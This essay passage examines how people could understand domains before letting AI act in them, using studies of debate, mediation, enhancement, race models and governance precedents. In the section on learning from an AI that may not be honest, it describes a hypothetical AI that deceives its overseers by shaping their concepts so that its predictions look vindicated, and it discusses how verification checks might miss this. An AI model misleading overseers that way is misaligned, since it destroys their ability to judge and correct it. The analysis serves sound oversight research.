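In a debate, each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about stories the judges had not read. Judges chose correctly 84 percent of the time when two people who knew the story argued for different answers, and 74 percent of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that was right only half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with a single expert. Khan and colleagues (2024) then used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent without help.

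Debate may therefore help people reach correct verdicts sooner. But a judge can learn which answer is right without learning much else about the story, and would then struggle with a question nobody had debated. The debaters could also quote the text to prove a point, and no such text exists for deciding whether the teacher on the depression drug is better off.

AI can mediate among people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had members of small groups write down their opinions on political questions. An AI drafted statements meant to represent the whole group, the members ranked and criticized them, and the AI revised its draft. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

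However, a group can agree on a statement because it is vague. Everyone might endorse "Doctors should offer the drug to patients who will benefit", even if some take "benefit" to mean relief from suffering and others think it includes keeping one's old attachments. The mediator would then have produced agreement without making the concept more precise. Asking members to judge the same patients separately, as in the earlier test of concepts, would reveal the difference.

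### Learning from an AI that may not be honest

All these methods are partly circular. People want to understand a domain so that they can judge what an AI does there, but they would get much of their understanding from an AI. If it misled them, they might confidently approve the actions they were supposed to prevent. The illusions of understanding described earlier would make this harder to notice.

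The grandmasters had good protection against a dishonest teacher, because they could play out AlphaZero's moves on a board and see what happened. Mathematicians have some protection too. Once a computer has checked a proof, a misleading explanation can waste their time or give them a wrong idea of why the theorem holds, but it can't make the theorem false. In medicine, people can compare the AI's explanation with what happens to patients.

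Checking outcomes protects people less when they are unsure which outcomes are good. An AI trying to get the depression drug approved could describe every effect accurately while teaching people to think of "benefit" as relief from suffering. Its predictions would come true, and the people it had taught would agree that patients had benefited.

Using independent AI systems to explain a drug could reduce the risk that people never learn of one of its dangers. Two systems from different developers might each explain the drug without seeing the other's account, while a third checked the accounts for disagreements. If each explanation left out one danger in ten, and the omissions were unrelated, both would leave out only 1 percent of the dangers. But systems trained on similar texts by similar methods probably share some blind spots. If all such systems missed the same 5 percent of dangers, adding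 a hundred more would not help, and people would still need human teachers, including patients, to learn about those dangers.

People could also have a weaker AI, which they have more reason to trust, check a stronger AI's explanation step by step. The weaker AI could notice a gap in the explanation even if it couldn't have found the explanation itself.

These precautions take time. If hearing a second explanation and resolving the disagreements made studying take a third longer, that would cancel the 1.27-fold speedup found in the Middlebury College experiment by Contractor and Reyes. People could reserve these checks for the claims that matter most to their judgment of a domain.

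### Drugs, implants, embryos and emulations

Enhancement would change the learners instead of the teaching. It would speed up understanding only if it improved how people think or remember, because faster reading or typing does little for someone who is stuck on an argument.

Drugs are available now, but the evidence for them is weak. Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, gave 39 players stimulants or a placebo before quick games against a computer. The drugs did not significantly improve results overall, and players taking them thought longer and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those losses, players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo.

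In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested stimulants on forty people who had to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit in a knapsack. The drugs made them try harder but less effectively. Stimulants may help tired experts work longer, which would add to learning capacity, but research has not shown that they make an hour of study much more productive.

Brain-computer interfaces mainly raise the rate of output. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, close to the 10 bits per second at which Zheng and Meister estimate that people process information in ordinary tasks. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) turned a paralyzed patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal speech, and about one word in four was wrong.

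Such devices are very valuable to people who can't move or speak. Even much faster versions would do little for a healthy mathematician, because typing speed isn't what limits anyone's understanding of the Riemann proof. A device that sent text straight into the brain would likewise speed up only input. An implant that improved memory or reasoning would be different, but data rates are no guide to how well one might work.

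Selecting embryos for intelligence could speed up human understanding, but only slightly and after a long delay. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Better genetic predictions could increase that gain. Editing genes might eventually do more, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so scientists would have to make many changes safely. In either case, a child conceived in 2027 would probably not finish a doctorate until the 2050s.

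Brain emulation could in principle provide the whole speedup. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. If it ran ten times faster than the person's brain, it could do 500 hours of study in 50 hours, and people could make many copies of it.

The technology to emulate a human brain is a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how to reproduce what a brain does. AI may bring emulation closer, but nobody can say with confidence when it will arrive.

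Copies of one person would also add less understanding than the same number of different people. A thousand emulations of one doctor would begin with the same training and mistakes, so their agreement about a patient would count for little more than the doctor's own opinion.

The understanding requirement would also apply to enhancement itself. A drug or implant that changed how people think might also change what they want, as the depression treatment does. With emulations, people would have to decide whether a copy of the teacher is the teacher, whether it can suffer and whether its judgment can substitute for hers. Until they could answer such questions, AI could study emulation but not create emulations, so people would have to do this part of their learning at the old speed.

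## Whether the requirement could hold under competition

A company or country that holds its AI back until people understand a domain loses time to any competitor that doesn't, so it may drop the restriction before people have learned much. Whether the requirement would collapse this way depends on how much of an AI's work has to wait, how much a rival gains by going first, and whether anyone can detect a rival that does.

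### The advantage of not asking

Once AI makes better strategic decisions than people, consulting people mostly adds delay. An AI that can act immediately then has an advantage over an equally capable one that has to explain itself first. Speed already gives this kind of advantage in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares within a thousandth of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, so a firm whose staff approved every order could not compete. Trading programs choose from a narrow range of predefined actions, but an AI that ran a whole company or army would have the same advantage across a much wider range of actions.

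The understanding requirement avoids part of this problem because it delays an AI only in new domains. It might hardly affect a firm in a settled business, but it would constantly delay one that keeps inventing new kinds of product.

Stock markets also show how a restriction can survive among very fast competitors. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before mid-afternoon. No firm falls behind its rivals during the halt because they all trade through the same exchanges and must stop together, whereas AI developers have no shared exchange that could stop them all at once.

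### How far behind a restricted actor would fall

If one country holds its AI back in every new domain and grows 10 percent a year, while a rival with an equally large economy lets its AI act at once and grows 30 percent, the rival's economy will be 2.3 times as large after five years (1.3⁵ / 1.1⁵ = 3.71 / 1.61).

Now suppose only a fifth of the first country's activity has to wait. If that share stays constant, its economy grows 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent a year, and after five years the rival's economy is only 1.17 times as large. The rival would need almost 27 years to get as far ahead as it did in five under the broad restriction.

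The outcome also depends on how many countries take part. If those that follow the requirement start with 90 percent of the world economy, a rival with the other 10 percent overtakes them after about 13 years under the broad restriction. Under the narrow one it takes about 70 years, which leaves a long time to persuade or pressure a single holdout.

These growth rates are invented, and the restricted fifth could matter more than its size suggests. If it includes weapons or the design of better AI, a rival might gain a decisive advantage while its economy is still small. The same could be true of persuasion, which people have particular reason to understand before AI uses it on them. A narrow restriction is therefore a small disadvantage only if the restricted domains don't determine who wins.

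### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and the winner takes everything. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

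A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Each team chooses the s that serves it best, given what the others choose. Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

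s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in ability counts twice as much as skipping every precaution. The last two columns use the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
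|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's abilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's ability has less to gain from taking risks. There are exceptions. For example, adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than skipping precautions, because the winner is then more likely to be a team able enough to win while being cautious.

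If waiting for understanding counts as a precaution, the model predicts that rivals will cut the wait short even when they would all be better off if everyone waited. This is the main reason to doubt that a voluntary requirement would last.

The model leaves out agreements between teams and anything that happens after the first AI is finished. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that with enough coordination they could take more precautions than each would choose alone. They also recommend steering research toward methods in which carelessness gains a team little time. Decoupling instead lets the race continue and shields people's deliberation from it.

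Any agreement would need inspectors, who might reveal which team is ahead. According to the model, that could be dangerous. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other. Inspectors could perhaps report whether each team is following the rules without reporting how advanced its AI is.

### A conference that asks authors to understand their papers

Researchers introduced several restrictions of their own in 2026, and one resembles the understanding requirement. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the reasons for studying it. The 2027 conference therefore lets authors use AI freely but adopts new rules as an experiment:

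- *Five papers per author.* The limit should keep the number of submissions low enough for the program committee to discuss them properly.
- *Named authors.* People should be willing to stand behind their work, and the committee can more easily find reviewers without conflicts of interest.
- *Public papers.* Authors have a reason to submit finished work, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality.
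- *A video.* An author explains the paper, so that the committee can tell whether the authors understand the result and could present it.

The two previous conferences each drew about 800 papers. The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. By early November, the conference had listed 1,665.

STOC's total alone does not show that its limit of five papers per author failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions also rose by 66 percent at ITCS, another theory conference. They tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, even though ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each and newcomers to one. STOC's limit affects only people who would otherwise have submitted six or more papers. One name appears on five papers in a row near the top of STOC's list, so the limit may have stopped a few authors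 from submitting more, but it could have done little to reduce submissions from a large number of new authors.

The total is even less useful for judging the video rule, since the list dates from before the videos were due on November 16. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with an author visible on screen. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, far less than studying the papers would take.

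The video is still a fairly weak test. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk, and nobody asks them questions during it, so a careful author could rehearse an explanation without being able to go beyond it. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) had proposed a separate track for papers to which AI was the main contributor. Their authors would have to declare that they understood the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. A declaration is easier to fake than a video, but questions at the conference would expose some false declarations.

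The committee could judge the video rule by counting the papers that arrived without a video and those that reviewers rejected for a poor talk. It could then see how well speakers answer questions in June 2027. There is a good chance that authors will follow the rule, because they want a place on STOC's program and taking an unexplained paper to another conference won't get them one.

### A limit on submissions

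The repository arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It described the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out how authors should use AI. The cap protects moderators' time but does not require authors to understand the work they submit.

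In October, submissions rose despite the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have slowed growth. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1 percent, from 1,345 to 1,360, whereas monthly totals had grown by an average of almost 3 percent a month over the previous two years.

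One month is too short to show whether the cap caused the slowdown, since submissions also vary with the season and conference deadlines. For example, a version of STOC's *Call for Papers* required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before November 2. That rule was meant to improve submissions to STOC, but it may also account for some of October's 1,789 additional papers.

Authors can also get around the cap quite easily, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expected large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Four co-authors who took turns could post eight papers a month.

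### Asking companies to abstain

Some mathematicians wanted AI companies to stop working on open problems altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding in September. Its members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated texts. They may also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work.

OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The advisory group (AGMAI) published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. But it had no power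 to make them stop, and the rest of its advice assumed they would continue. A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

The association objected the next day in AHM's *Statements* (2026), saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored the central request of the group whose advice it cited. It denied that the release advanced mathematics, called it "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

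Aaronson replied that it was "totally untenable" to demand that nobody use AI to solve open problems. He argued that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that the objectors had given no reason why holding back would serve the public and not just their own careers. No one could enforce the demand either, because the same abilities will soon spread to everyone with a GPT or Claude subscription. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the disruption but said the work must continue.

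Aaronson is a little unfair to the association, which did give a public reason, that the norms of research keep mathematics trustworthy. But the point about enforcement is hard to answer, because a person can have an AI work on a problem in private without leaving any trace, and only one person needs to publish the solution.

The point applies less well to restrictions on AI development, and Aaronson still wants mathematicians to press companies over the pace of AI progress. Anyone with a subscription can use a finished model, but training a leading one requires enormous data centers, which few organizations can afford and inspectors can find.

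The understanding requirement leaves research free, and some violations of it would also be easy to notice. A company could hardly sell thousands of people the drug that changes what patients want without anyone noticing. It could much more easily hide an AI trying a new trading strategy or a new way of persuading customers, since either could look like ordinary business.

### A model held back for two months

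One company restricted a product while its rivals were advancing quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organizations so they could make their software more secure. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

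The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic imposed it on itself for security reasons. It gave defenders time to repair their software, but Anthropic didn't make the general release depend on whether people had come to understand a new domain.

Waiting may also have done Anthropic little harm. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company that far ahead can wait two months without losing its lead, but it might not wait if a rival were only two weeks behind.

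### Drug approval

Restrictions on new drugs have lasted much longer. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence from controlled studies that a drug works.

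Drug companies have competed fiercely under these rules ever since. A company can't easily break the rules in secret, because a drug reaches millions of patients only through factories, doctors, pharmacies and insurers, any of whom can find out whether regulators have approved it. Skipping the trials wouldn't help a company overtake its rivals, because it would have nothing it could legally sell. Patents also reward companies that complete the process, because they keep imitators away for some years.

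The restriction has survived even though patients die while regulators study drugs that would have saved them. Political pressure has produced exceptions, however. Since 1992, American regulators have been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and have companies confirm the benefit later. An understanding requirement would probably acquire similar exceptions, which would be safest where people can still reverse what the AI has done.

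Drug approval is only a partial precedent for this requirement. Regulators judge tested results and may approve a drug whose mechanism nobody can explain, as they did with lithium. Competition between countries also works differently, because a country that approves a heart drug two years before another helps its patients sooner but gains no power over the country that waited, while a country whose AI is two years ahead in planning military operations might gain such power.

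### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some of them feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

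By most accounts, everyone complied with the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded.

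This is the closest historical parallel to the understanding requirement. Scientists stopped a class of actions because they could not yet judge the consequences, then allowed them in stages. But they did not wait for anything like full understanding, and many of their first risk estimates were educated guesses.

The moratorium had several advantages that AI lacks. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their members mostly knew each other. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the violation. The people asking for a pause led the field, were giving up their own experiments, and shared the fear of an accident. And since nobody had a product to sell, they stood to lose little from a seven-month pause except credit for being first.

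Compliance with the NIH guidelines became harder once there was a reward for being first. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, and one of them, in San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones, and the violation became public that autumn. The guidelines also did not bind companies that used only private money. They might have been much harder to sustain if the feared accidents had remained plausible, but none occurred, and the NIH soon began to relax the rules.

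### Rules that governments are considering

The American laws and proposals of late 2026 restrict AI in quite different ways. The table also includes a voluntary international declaration for comparison.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
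| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may build superintelligent AI or systems with certain "precursor" traits, and advanced development pauses | Introduced in Congress in September 2026, not passed |
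| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026 |

None of these measures would keep AI out of a domain until people understand it. The state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. That could help people notice violations if a stricter rule existed. The audits in Illinois could be particularly useful, because auditors who already examine a developer's safety work could also check whether its AI had stayed within the domains where people had allowed it to act.

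The penalties would have to be larger, however. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and few companies would give up a profitable new domain to avoid it.

The proposed federal ban goes further than the understanding requirement in one way, since it would stop developers from building certain systems at all. The ban would be easier to enforce at data centers, but people would lose whatever such systems could teach them. Its prospects are poor for now. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Reason reported in November that Representative Greg Casar, one of the bill's two sponsors, had called a narrower ban, on AI that builds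 better AI, a priority for the next Congress. President Trump told foreign leaders that month that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

An American law would leave developers abroad free to continue. On November 23, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. The Paris Call is only a voluntary promise, but neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, has signed it.

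### Where a restriction could last

The moratorium worked because few people could break it, others would have noticed, waiting did little harm and everyone feared the same accident. Drug approval has lasted even though it lacks some of these advantages. Many companies make drugs, and some patients die because of the wait, but governments can detect and punish violations. So within one country, a law can make up for many competitors or a lack of shared fear, if officials can detect violations.

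No government can punish the others for breaking the requirement, so countries would find it easiest to keep in domains that give a rival little power. If one country allowed the treatment for depression early, for example, it might have happier patients or regret its haste, but neither outcome would force its neighbors to follow. Countries could keep different rules for years, and the cautious ones could learn from what happened elsewhere.

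The requirement would be much harder to maintain for the design of better AI. A country that waited could lose its influence over everything else, and a rival could do much of the work inside data centers that outsiders never see. Only a few developers can train the most capable models today, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but their number could grow as the technology spreads. Some developers also worry most about losing control of AI, while others worry most about losing to a competitor.

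A country could reduce its risk by promising to wait only while inspectors confirm that its rivals are waiting too. It would then fall behind only until the inspectors discovered a violation. If a cheating rival's economy grew 30 percent a year while the country's grew 10 percent, and inspectors took six months to notice, the rival's economy would gain about 9 percent relative to the country's. Most countries could survive that, but if the rival had spent those six months letting AI design more capable AI, economic growth might be a poor measure of its lead.
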